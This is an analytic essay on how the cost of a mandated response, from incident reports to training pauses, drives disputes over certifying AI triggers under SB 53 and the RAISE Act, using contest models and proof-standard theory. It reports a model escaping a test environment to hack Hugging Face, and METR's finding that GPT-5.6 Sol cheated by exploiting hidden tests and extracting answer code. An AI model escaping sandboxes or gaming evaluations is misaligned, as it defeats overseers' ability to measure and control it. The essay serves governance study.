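# How the cost of a forced response affects disputes over whether an AI trigger has been met

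## From a warning sign to a forced response, and where disputes arise

An emergency rule for AI specifies an event and the response it requires, such as a report to a government office, a pause in training or, in the most extreme case, the shutdown of the computers that run the models. The response is required only once somebody finds that the event has happened. The claim is that the costlier the response, the harder those who would bear the cost will fight that finding.

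The *trigger* is the event or measurement that the rule names. Some triggers are real-world events, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Others are test results, often showing that a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards. *Certification* is the official finding that the trigger has occurred, and the *mandated response* is the action the rule then requires.

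*Severity* is how large a loss the mandated response imposes on those who must bear it. A party's *stake* is what it gains or loses if the certifier finds that the trigger has been met rather than not met. A three-month pause forced on one developer is severe, and that developer's stake is a large loss. A rival that may keep training gains from the same finding. A *faction* is a group with a shared stake, which might be a developer, a government, a set of investors or a coalition of safety groups. A company can contain more than one faction, since the staff who worry about a model and the staff who have promised it to customers may want opposite findings.

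### From the event to the response

Reporting duties are the simplest complete example. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, keeps the 24-hour duty and cuts the ordinary deadline to 72 hours, according to its final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

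An incident starts when a model does something it should not. Monitoring software or an employee records it. Staff, and then lawyers, compare the record with the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Someone with authority then decides whether the incident meets that definition. If it does, the report goes out.

The developer certifies whether the trigger has been met, at least at first. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' submissions and may review reports from the public, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors inside the company. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report.

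### Where a party can object

Disputes can arise over the measurement itself. Logs can be incomplete, and test answers can leak. Two laboratories can also compute the same statistic in ways that make their results impossible to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this complaint about OpenAI's proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

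People who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether it fits the wording of the rule. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts. SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

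The statute's wording makes it easy to see how a break-in could slip through. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm, where the law reserves that phrase for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
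- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require actual harm. It counts only if the model deceived its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company whose model escapes during a test can dispute whether the test was designed to elicit what the model did, and how large an increase in risk is material.

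SB 53 even defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. A theft of model weights that causes only property damage counts under the act's whistleblower protections but not under its reporting requirements. An employee and an employer could therefore disagree about whether an incident had occurred, with each quoting the act correctly.

Sometimes the harm is clear but its cause is disputed. Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk is one to which the model would "materially contribute", and both exclude harm that a model does in combination with other software if its own contribution was not material. If a criminal group stole a billion dollars using a chatbot and a set of ordinary hacking tools, the developer could accept that the theft happened and still dispute how much the chatbot contributed. The New York State Senate included a clause that preserves a large developer's freedom to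 assert that some other person, entity or "factor" may be responsible.

Disputes can also arise over the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be before the certifier confirms that the trigger has been met, and the *burden of proof*, which settles who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. In it, the company says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even with no direct evidence. That is a low standard of proof, and doubt counts against the developer. But OpenAI describes this as a precaution it has taken, and does not promise to take it every time. The general test in the same document is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which would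 be hard to enforce because two conscientious reviewers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

OpenAI makes that judgement about its own models, so the certifier has about as large a stake in the result as anyone. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not consider the evaluation "robust formal oversight". An evaluator without such an agreement could publish more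 freely but would know less, which would give a developer grounds to dismiss its findings.

New York changed its position on when the RAISE Act's 72-hour clock starts. In the version the legislature first passed, it started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to Mondaq. The governor's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, described a clock that would start only when the developer had determined that an incident had occurred. The final text includes both starting points, joined by "or", and doesn't specify that the earlier one governs, though that is surely the natural reading.

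These clocks can produce very different deadlines. A developer's staff might notice odd logs on day 1, have good reason by day 3 to believe an incident occurred, and reach a formal determination on day 20. The report would be due on day 6 if the clock starts at reasonable belief, but on day 23 if it starts at the determination, and a developer that never finished investigating would never start the second clock. California's deadline of 15 days from "discovering" the incident could fall on day 16 or day 35, depending on whether discovery means seeing the logs or understanding them.

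Even when a duty is clear, people can disagree about whether the company has met it. In September 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation matters legally because California can penalise a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework.

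Finally, a party can try to change the rule. An early version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put its penalties at up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final text has no such bar on deployment, and it caps the penalties at $1 million and $3 million. It also has a narrower definition of a reportable incident. Under the earlier wording, according to Mondaq, reportable events could include a model autonomously doing something other than what a user asked. That seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in far better than the final definition does. These changes don't prove that anybody's stake drove the rewrite. They also brought New York's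 law closer to California's, which is a respectable reason by itself.

California lets large developers revise part of the rule on their own. Each must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds it uses, and comply with it, but may make material changes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California for a stricter rule, Engadget reported. Its proposed amendment to SB 53 would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls.

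### One model, three readings

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a useful case because METR measured carefully and still did not get one clear result. METR expresses a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a person would need for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against mistaking this for how long the model can run.

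METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as set. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated, and it published the result under each of three methods.

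| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven 40-hour weeks of human work, about 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

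Suppose, as an invented example, that a law forced a developer to pause training once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours. The developer could accurately cite METR's figure of 11.3 hours, and add that it came from METR's standard method. A coalition that wants the pause could cite 71 or 270 hours, which are also accurate quotations from METR, and add that a model able to extract hidden source code has shown the sort of skill that worried the legislators.

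Tighter drafting would only partly resolve these disputes. If the law allowed certification only when the whole confidence interval lay above 40 hours, the 71-hour reading would fall short, because its interval starts at 13. If the developer instead had to rule out a horizon of 40 hours, the 71-hour reading could not do that, and even the 11.3-hour reading has an interval that ends at 40, so lawyers could argue about rounding. The law might also order evaluators to count all cheating as failure. That would settle which row of the table to use, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so whoever wrote those would have some influence over the result.

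METR instead looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. That judgment was probably sensible, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, and a critic who distrusted the company would have no particular reason to trust them.

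### What each response costs, and who pays

The immediate burden of filing an incident report is small, mostly staff time and some legal exposure, because both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Failing to report is also fairly cheap. California's penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them.

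In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. "A six-week delay is very substantial," wrote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). No trigger forced the delay. Amodei says in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) that no safety or security incident caused it. According to SmarterX, OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI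 later cited the competitive cost of the September pause as a reason for common industry standards.

More people pay as the responses get more severe.

| Response | Who pays | Where it stands at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer, in staff time and legal exposure | Law in California; law in New York from 1 January 2027 |
| Extra safeguards | The developer; users whose harmless requests the safeguards block | Company policy, which both state laws oblige large developers to publish and follow |
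| Restricted release | The developer, in lost sales; customers who go without | Company policy: OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model while its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. New York dropped its bar on deployment |
| Pause of one training run | The developer and its investors, in time lost to rivals | Company decisions, by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Pause of all frontier training | The developer, its investors and customers; across a whole industry, chip and cloud suppliers too | OpenAI's own decision in September 2026, for its most capable models; no industry-wide duty in either state law |
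| Compute shutdown | All of the above, plus data-centre owners and anyone whose services run on the same machines | In neither state law; a matter for proposals |

Several proposals would write the costly responses into law. Amodei's legislative outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI has proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, The Decoder reported. So far, the two state laws directly compel only low-cost responses. The companies that paused in 2026 chose to do so, and no certifier has yet had to use either law to force a pause on a developer that wanted to continue.

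### Honest disagreement and disputes driven by the stake

Many objections have nothing to do with anyone's stake. A person disagrees honestly if they would read the evidence the same way with their stake removed or reversed; if their reading would change, the stake is driving the dispute. Unfortunately, nobody can observe how that person would read the evidence with a different stake. A statistician may think that cheating should count as failure because a time horizon ought to measure work done properly. A lawyer may have noticed that counting it as failure gives the lowest number. They will make the same argument in much the same words, and it is equally good whoever makes it.

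The two also mix. A manager who has spent a year on a model may find the reassuring reading more persuasive without intending to mislead anyone. A company whose ten analysts disagree can publish the reading that suits it, and a campaign group can publish the most alarming one. The positions in the dispute then still depend on what each side stands to gain or lose, and a faction can push a certifier into a *missed alarm* (failing to certify a trigger that did occur) or a *false alarm* (certifying one that did not), even if everyone says only what they believe.

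A party's position is more credible if it named its preferred scoring method before the test and kept to it after a bad result, or if it reads a rival's results the way it reads its own. A better check would hold the evidence fixed and vary only the severity of the response, which is not evidence of what happened. However, a certifier with no stake might reasonably want stronger proof before ordering a shutdown than before asking for a report, so a changed view of the facts should arouse more suspicion than a demand for greater certainty about them.

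Changing the method after seeing the result does not show bad faith either. METR declined to rely on its standard scoring after seeing how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and it was right to do so because the cheating had exposed a weakness in the measurement. A developer that dropped a scoring method after an unwelcome result might have an equally good reason, but it would look much the same to outsiders if it had none.

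## Why a costlier response draws more dispute

A developer facing a possible pause and a coalition that wants the pause each have to decide how much to spend on disputing or defending the finding. Economists' standard model for this sort of fight is a *contest*, in which each party spends money or effort to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the loser doesn't get its spending back. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives lawsuits, lobbying and bids for public contracts as examples. In a dispute over certification, the prize is the finding, and the spending goes on lawyers, expert reports, repeat tests and meetings with officials.

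### The contest model

The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known version in 1980. Suppose the developer spends x to persuade the certifier that the trigger has not been met, and a safety coalition spends y to persuade it of the opposite. The developer's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

x / (x + y)

If the developer spends $3 million and the coalition spends $1 million, the developer wins three times in four. Write V₁ for the developer's stake and V₂ for the coalition's. The developer then chooses x to make this as large as possible:

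V₁ · x / (x + y) − x

Each extra dollar improves the developer's chance by less than the dollar before it. The developer should stop when one more dollar would buy exactly one dollar's worth of extra chance, and calculus puts that point at V₁y/(x + y)² = 1. The matching condition for the coalition is V₂x/(x + y)² = 1. In equilibrium both conditions hold, so neither side could do better by changing its own spending alone. It follows that V₁y = V₂x, which means that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting back gives the rest:

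- The developer spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)².
- The coalition spends V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)².
- Together they spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).
- The developer wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

Corchón derives these results more generally, for any number of contestants and for contestants whose costs of effort differ. The formulas do not account for whether the trigger actually occurred, a serious omission that a later version of the model partly corrects.

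### Three disputes with different stakes

The figures below are invented. A reporting duty might put $9 million at stake for a developer, including losses from lawsuits and bad publicity that could follow a report. A long pause might put $900 million at stake.

| Mandated response | Developer's stake | Coalition's stake | Developer spends | Coalition spends | Total | Developer's chance of winning |
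|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 9 | 3 | 1.69 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Long pause, strong coalition | 900 | 300 | 168.75 | 56.25 | 225 | 75% |
| Long pause, weak coalition | 900 | 3 | 2.98 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 99.7% |

When the coalition is strong and the required response changes from a report to a pause, both sides' stakes rise a hundredfold, and so does spending on the dispute. The developer's chance of winning stays at 75 percent because the coalition's spending rises in proportion to the developer's. In this case, a more severe response makes the open dispute larger but doesn't make a missed alarm more likely.

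With a weak coalition, the developer still has $900 million at stake but spends only about $3 million, because the coalition spends only about $10,000. The certifier almost always denies the trigger, after a dispute not much bigger than the one over the report. Someone who measured the problem by the amount of open argument would probably think this rule was working well.

A costlier response draws a harder fight only if the stakes rise on both sides. In this model, the two sides' total spending is always less than the smaller of their stakes, so a dispute with a coalition that has $3 million at stake can't reach $225 million, however much the developer stands to lose. When only the developer's stake rises, the developer denies that the trigger has been met and faces little opposition.

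Corchón also calculates that a party would rather fight than settle the matter by tossing a coin if its stake is more than about 2.4 times the other side's. In the dispute with a strong coalition, the developer expects to gain $506 million from the fight, compared with certain defeat and after paying for the fight, and $450 million from a free coin toss. The coalition expects about $19 million from the fight and $150 million from the toss. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer would therefore have a reason to oppose letting a certifier whom nobody could influence decide.

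People playing the game in a laboratory behave roughly as the model predicts. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) reports an earlier experiment in which pairs competed for a prize worth $8. Under the formula, each player should spend $2, for a combined 50 percent of the prize. They spent $2.24 each on average, or a combined 56 percent. A follow-up experiment found that risk aversion could explain the gap. This supports the predicted level of spending fairly well, but the prize was $8 for everyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether people spend a hundred times as much when the stake is a hundred times as large.

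### When arguing makes less difference

The same $900 million stake should produce less dispute if spending does less to sway the certifier. Tullock allowed for this with an exponent, usually written r, that changes the developer's chance of winning to:

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

At r = 0, each side wins half the time whatever it spends. At r = 1, its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and above r = 1, a small lead in spending brings a larger lead in the odds. If both sides have the same stake V, each spends rV/4. If that stake is $900 million, each spends $225 million at r = 1 and $45 million at r = 0.2.

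The formula holds for values of r above 0 and up to 2. At r = 2, each side spends half the prize for an even chance of winning it, so on average neither gains anything. Above 2, as Baye and colleagues explain, the formula would have each side spend more than half the prize for the same even chance, so either would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spends nothing, the other can cut its own spending to almost nothing, and the first side then gains by spending again. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so the sides must vary their spending unpredictably. Baye and colleagues prove that even then, the sides' combined spending doesn't exceed the prize on average.

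For an AI trigger, r depends on how much room the wording and the measurements leave for argument. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol left a lot of room because the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A good argument for one scoring method could decide such a case. A trigger based on training compute would leave less room, although lawyers could still argue about which operations to count. The formula multiplies the stake by r, so a response ten times as costly need not cause more dispute if the drafters also make the finding a tenth as sensitive to argument.

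That result is useful, but r is a crude way to represent good evidence. A certifier with r = 0 decides by coin toss. A low r could describe a certifier who follows decisive evidence and ignores lobbying, but it could equally describe one who ignores everyone, including the people who are right.

Corchón also covers a version of the model that handles evidence better. Each side starts with a chance of winning, q₁ or q₂, which can represent the evidence before anyone spends anything. Spending then shifts the odds. If both sides have the same stake, V, each spends q₁q₂V, and the odds end where they started because the two efforts cancel out. With $900 million at stake on each side, each spends $225 million if the evidence is evenly balanced, $81 million if it favours one side by 90 to 10, and about $9 million if it favours one side by 99 to 1.

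The picture is messier when the stakes are unequal. Putting the strong-coalition figures of $900 million and $300 million into the same formula gives these totals:

| Developer's starting chance, on the evidence | Total spending ($ million) | Developer's final chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 225 | 75% |
| 25% | 300 | 50% |
| 10% | 225 | 25% |
| 1% | 34 | 3% |

As the evidence against the developer gets stronger, total spending on the dispute rises at first, because the developer would otherwise have had a large advantage and the evidence makes the contest more even. Spending falls well below its original level only when the evidence is close to conclusive. The developer's larger stake improves its chances of winning throughout. When the evidence alone would give it one chance in ten, it wins one time in four. Somewhat better tests could therefore increase dispute before they reduce it, so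 an increase would not show that the tests had failed.

### Why the stakes are so often lopsided

A pause costs a handful of companies and their investors a great deal, but if it prevents a disaster, it benefits a very large number of people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are bad at fighting for what they want because each member hopes the others will do the work. This *free-rider problem* makes the weak-coalition case more realistic than it may look.

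In Corchón's model, each member of a group decides how much to contribute. If the cost of effort is proportional to the effort, the group's total effort depends on what the result is worth to an individual member, not on the number of members. Suppose that each of 300 million people would pay $1 to have a pause go ahead. Their combined stake is $300 million, the same as the strong coalition's. Unless they can organise, though, they will together make only as much effort as one person with a $1 stake. The developer is a single company, so it can act on its whole $900 million stake.

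Olson's stronger claim, that large groups exert less total effort than small ones, holds up less well. Corchón shows that when every member has the same stake and finds each extra bit of effort harder than the last, the larger group exerts more effort in total, although each member does less. Later work that he describes partly supports Olson's claim for prizes that the winners must divide, such as money, because members of a large group get smaller shares. Safety from a dangerous model isn't divided this way, since protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. On this account, the public is weak because each person thinks they have little at stake, and its size is not a handicap.

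Advocacy groups exist partly to solve this problem, by collecting money from people who care more than most. They may still be unable to spend the amount that is optimal in the model. If a coalition valued a pause at $300 million but could raise only $5 million, the developer's best reply would be to spend about $62 million, which would give it about a 93 percent chance of winning the finding. Developers can have a free-rider problem too, because each would prefer that another pay for the lawyers if a pause would cover the whole industry. Their problem is milder because there are only a few frontier developers, and the largest has so much to lose that it would have reason to spend even if nobody else contributed.

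### Rivals who gain from a pause

The certification side does sometimes include a party with a large, concentrated stake, namely a competitor that could catch up or win customers during the pause. Corchón gives an established firm and a new entrant as an example of parties with opposite preferences over a policy, and a developer and its rival would be in much the same position. OpenAI complained about the competitive cost of its September 2026 pause, which suggests that developers take this kind of loss seriously.

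Suppose the developer would lose $900 million from a pause and a rival would gain $600 million. In the basic model, the developer spends $216 million, the rival spends $144 million, and the developer's chance of winning falls to 60 percent. A safety coalition with $3 million at stake would spend nothing, since the rival is already spending much more than the coalition would alone.

The rival's involvement could correct an imbalance, and its engineers might be the outsiders best able to spot a misleading test result. But its $600 million gain doesn't depend on whether the trigger has been met, so it has the same reason to push for certification on weak evidence as on strong evidence. A severe response can therefore create pressure for a false alarm as well as for a missed one. A certifier who distrusts the developer's experts because of who pays them should also consider who pays the other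 side's experts.

Two things could restrain the rival. If the mandated response is a pause for every frontier developer, the rival must stop too and gains little or nothing from the finding. If the certifier accepts weak evidence against one company, it may later accept equally weak evidence against the rival. The second restraint depends on the rival expecting to reach the same position, and a company far behind the frontier might not worry about that for some time.

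### How much proof an impartial certifier should want

A certifier with nothing to gain or lose should also care what the response costs, because the cost affects how bad it would be to make a mistake. Suppose the certifier thinks that the trigger has been met with probability p. Let C be the net cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the net loss avoided by acting on a true one. Acting has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the certifier should certify when:

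p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a pause costs $900 million and would prevent $9 billion of harm if the trigger has been met. C is $900 million, and L is $8.1 billion, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the pause. The bar is 900/9,000, or 10 percent. The certifier should order the pause if the chance that the trigger has been met is above 10 percent, even though most pauses ordered on evidence that weak would be unnecessary. If the pause cost $2.7 billion and prevented the same harm, the bar would rise to 30 percent.

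That increase is legitimate, and a developer may be right to ask for it. But high stakes alone don't justify a higher bar. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance. An incident report that costs $9 million and prevents $90 million of harm has a bar of 10 percent, the same as the $900 million pause. A certifier should want more proof for a costlier response only if its cost has grown by a larger factor than the harm it prevents.

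Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces the use of this kind of formula in criminal law to two scholars working separately in the 1960s. One of them, Kaplan, started from the old maxim that convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one. He counted only mistakes and got a standard of proof of 91 percent. Later versions, including C/(C + L), also count the value of getting the answer right. Jellema reports that the same ten-to-one maxim can support a standard anywhere from 55 to 95 percent, depending on the value scholars give to correct verdicts.

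AI triggers are worse in this respect because nobody knows how much harm a pause would prevent. Someone who estimates that harm at $1 billion will want 90 percent certainty that the trigger has been met before imposing the $900 million pause, while someone who estimates it at $90 billion will accept 1 percent. They could agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether to certify. If a rule states the standard of proof in advance, people can at least have that argument before anyone knows whose model will be the first to be judged under the rule.

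The formula also shows how self-interest can raise a developer's bar. The certifier should count everyone's costs and everyone's safety. A developer that bears the full $900 million cost of the pause, but would suffer only a fifth of the $9 billion harm, would get a bar of 50 percent instead of 10 percent because it counts only its own losses. Counting everyone's losses can also lower the bar. If $600 million of the developer's loss is business that moves to a rival, the cost to society is closer to $300 million, and the bar falls to about 3 percent.

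Kaplow compares setting a standard of proof to a doctor's decision to treat a patient, and considers the analogy fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct. A pause is mostly this kind of measure because it is meant to prevent harm from a model that might be dangerous. The analogy fails where a rule changes what people do before anyone applies it. A developer that knows it could face a pause on 10 percent certainty may avoid running tests that might produce a suspicious result. Kaplow calls this kind of side effect *chilling*, and it is a reason to require somewhat more certainty than the simple formula would, or to make the tests compulsory.

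Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that under a reasonable-doubt test the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so imposing the maximum penalty for every offence could encourage crime. Earlier models had assumed that a government could set the two separately. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, explain the mechanism: a larger penalty makes a wrongful conviction weigh more heavily on the person deciding (corresponding to C), while a more harmful offence makes a wrongful acquittal weigh more (corresponding to L).

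The same thing could happen to an AI rule without any lobbying. Suppose a certifier would impose a three-month pause in 60 percent of the cases that deserve one, but a nine-month pause in only 15 percent. A developer whose model met the trigger would expect an average pause of 1.8 months under the three-month rule and 1.35 months under the nine-month rule. If the rule is meant to make developers more careful, the longer pause would weaken it.

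Baumann and Friehe tested the theory and did not find the effect. They put 504 people into groups of three. One member could take 10 or 20 points from another, depending on the version of the game, while gaining only 5. A third member then saw a coloured ball that gave an imperfect clue about whether the first had taken the points, and decided whether to impose a fixed penalty of 10 or 20 points. The quality of the evidence changed how often people punished, but the size of the penalty and the harm done did not. The punishers had no money at stake in the decision, which makes them a fair stand-in for an impartial certifier. However, the larger penalty was worth only €8, and each punisher saw only one penalty size, so they had nothing to compare it to. The result gives reason to doubt that people automatically demand stronger evidence when the penalty is larger, but it is weak evidence about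 what an official would do before shutting down a billion-dollar training run.

### Reputation, repetition and sincere belief

The contest model treats the dispute as a single fight between parties who care only about the finding. If a developer wins a denial, a leak or a lawsuit might later reveal the truth. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance of exposure, which would cost it $1 billion in lost customers and staff, its stake in winning falls from $900 million to $600 million. Against the strong coalition, total spending drops from $225 million to $200 million, and the developer's chance of winning from 75 percent to 67 percent. Reputation helps in this example, but only to the extent that outsiders can discover what happened.

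Repeated dealings with a certifier could make a developer more or less likely to dispute a finding. A developer that will need the same certifier to believe its next five safety reports has a reason not to lose credibility over a bad argument. It also has a reason to fight the first case unusually hard, because that case may settle how the certifier interprets the rule from then on. Even when a finding forces only an inexpensive response, the developer's stake can include part of the cost of a later, more severe response that the finding would make more likely.

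Many people in these disputes will sincerely believe their case. Engineers who are certain a test was faulty may object to a finding that would cost their company almost nothing, so the model would predict too little dispute over a report. Sincerity can also make a dispute harder to settle, because someone who thinks the certifier got the facts wrong may refuse compensation that someone only protecting an investment would accept. The model counts only the spending, so it can't separate sincere objections from convenient ones.

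The exact numbers also depend on the assumption that the *ratio* of the two sides' spending determines the odds. The economist Hirshleifer showed that the results change significantly if the *difference* in spending matters instead. In the ratio version, a party that spends $1 against an opponent who spends nothing is certain to win, which is hard to believe of any real certifier. This assumption partly explains the 99.7 percent in the weak-coalition case, whereas a conscientious official might well certify on good evidence even if nobody argued for it.

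Finally, the model treats all spending as an attempt to win, but some of it will also produce information. If a developer pays for a second evaluation and a coalition pays an expert to criticise it, the certifier may end up better informed than it would have been without a dispute. Money spent on delaying the hearing produces no such information. Two disputes could therefore each cost $225 million but differ greatly in how much of the money went on finding out what the AI model had done.

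## Evidence from experiments, juries and government findings

The cleanest way to test whether a costly response makes people resist a finding is to give two groups the same evidence and tell them to expect different responses. Psychologists have run similar experiments, mostly on climate change. Court records and government files offer less controlled evidence, but they cover real decisions about executions, wars and billions of dollars.

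### Climate science and the remedy attached to it

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often doubt a problem because they dislike its best-known remedy. American Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats, and Campbell and Kay suspected that many Republicans were reacting to the taxes and regulations usually proposed in response to climate change. The usual explanation had been that climate change frightens Republicans less.

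They ran four studies, three of them experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some participants saw a policy based on a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others saw one based on the free market, such as innovative green technology. The researchers also asked participants how much warming they themselves expected.

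According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 percent of Republicans who saw the regulatory policy expected at least as much warming as the statement had predicted, compared with 55 percent of those who saw the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

A 33-point gap is very large for a change of a few sentences, but the groups were small. If 188 people were split evenly between the two parties and the two policies, each group would have 47 members, and the gap's margin of error would be about 19 points either way. With 120 people, it would be about 23 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true effect could easily be half as large.

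Campbell and Kay then looked for the same pattern among liberals by asking people about violent home break-ins and varying whether the proposed solution was looser or tighter gun control. When the solution was looser gun control, people with liberal views on guns were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to conservatives or people who distrust scientists. A safety advocate who dislikes a response, such as handing control of a dangerous model to the military, might also become harder to convince that the trigger has been met.

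A more innocent explanation is that a Republican who reads about warming next to a proposal for a carbon tax may guess that an environmental campaigner wrote both, and may trust the temperature figure less for that reason. The reader would then be treating the remedy as a clue about the source, and it is sensible to discount a source you think is biased. Similarly, if the only people reporting that an AI model has crossed a threshold have wanted a pause for years, a developer's engineers might discount the report without thinking about what the pause would cost.

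The experiments also can't show that belief keeps falling as the remedy gets more expensive. Campbell and Kay compared a remedy that people disliked with one that they liked, rather than a small carbon tax with a large one. Kay told Duke University that a more threatening solution makes denial more likely, which is plausible, but comparing two remedies can't establish it. The disliked remedy conflicted with participants' politics, but none of them would personally have paid anything if the warming estimate turned out to be right.

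### Later tests, including a failure

*Not My Pandemic* (2021), by researchers at Texas Tech University and the University at Buffalo, tested solution aversion on COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text they read highlighted government regulation. Liberals who read about market-oriented solutions were less likely to support emergency authorisation of the vaccines. This second result is weaker evidence for solution aversion than it first appears, because opposing a policy is different from denying a danger.

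Comparing two remedies also can't show which one changed people's views. Regulation may have lowered Republicans' estimates of warming, or the free-market policy may have raised them. Researchers who studied attitudes to COVID-19 had the same problem. They wrote for Heterodox Academy that conservatives might be playing down the disease because it would justify restrictions they opposed, or liberals might be playing it up because it would justify restrictions they supported. Their data couldn't show which was happening more.

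Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, tested both possibilities on issues that liberals and conservatives did not already disagree about. In four experiments, the two sides began to disagree about how serious an issue was once it was paired with a liberal or conservative solution. The researchers attribute this partly to solution aversion and partly to what they call *solution attraction*, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. They also found evidence that zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss, plays a role.

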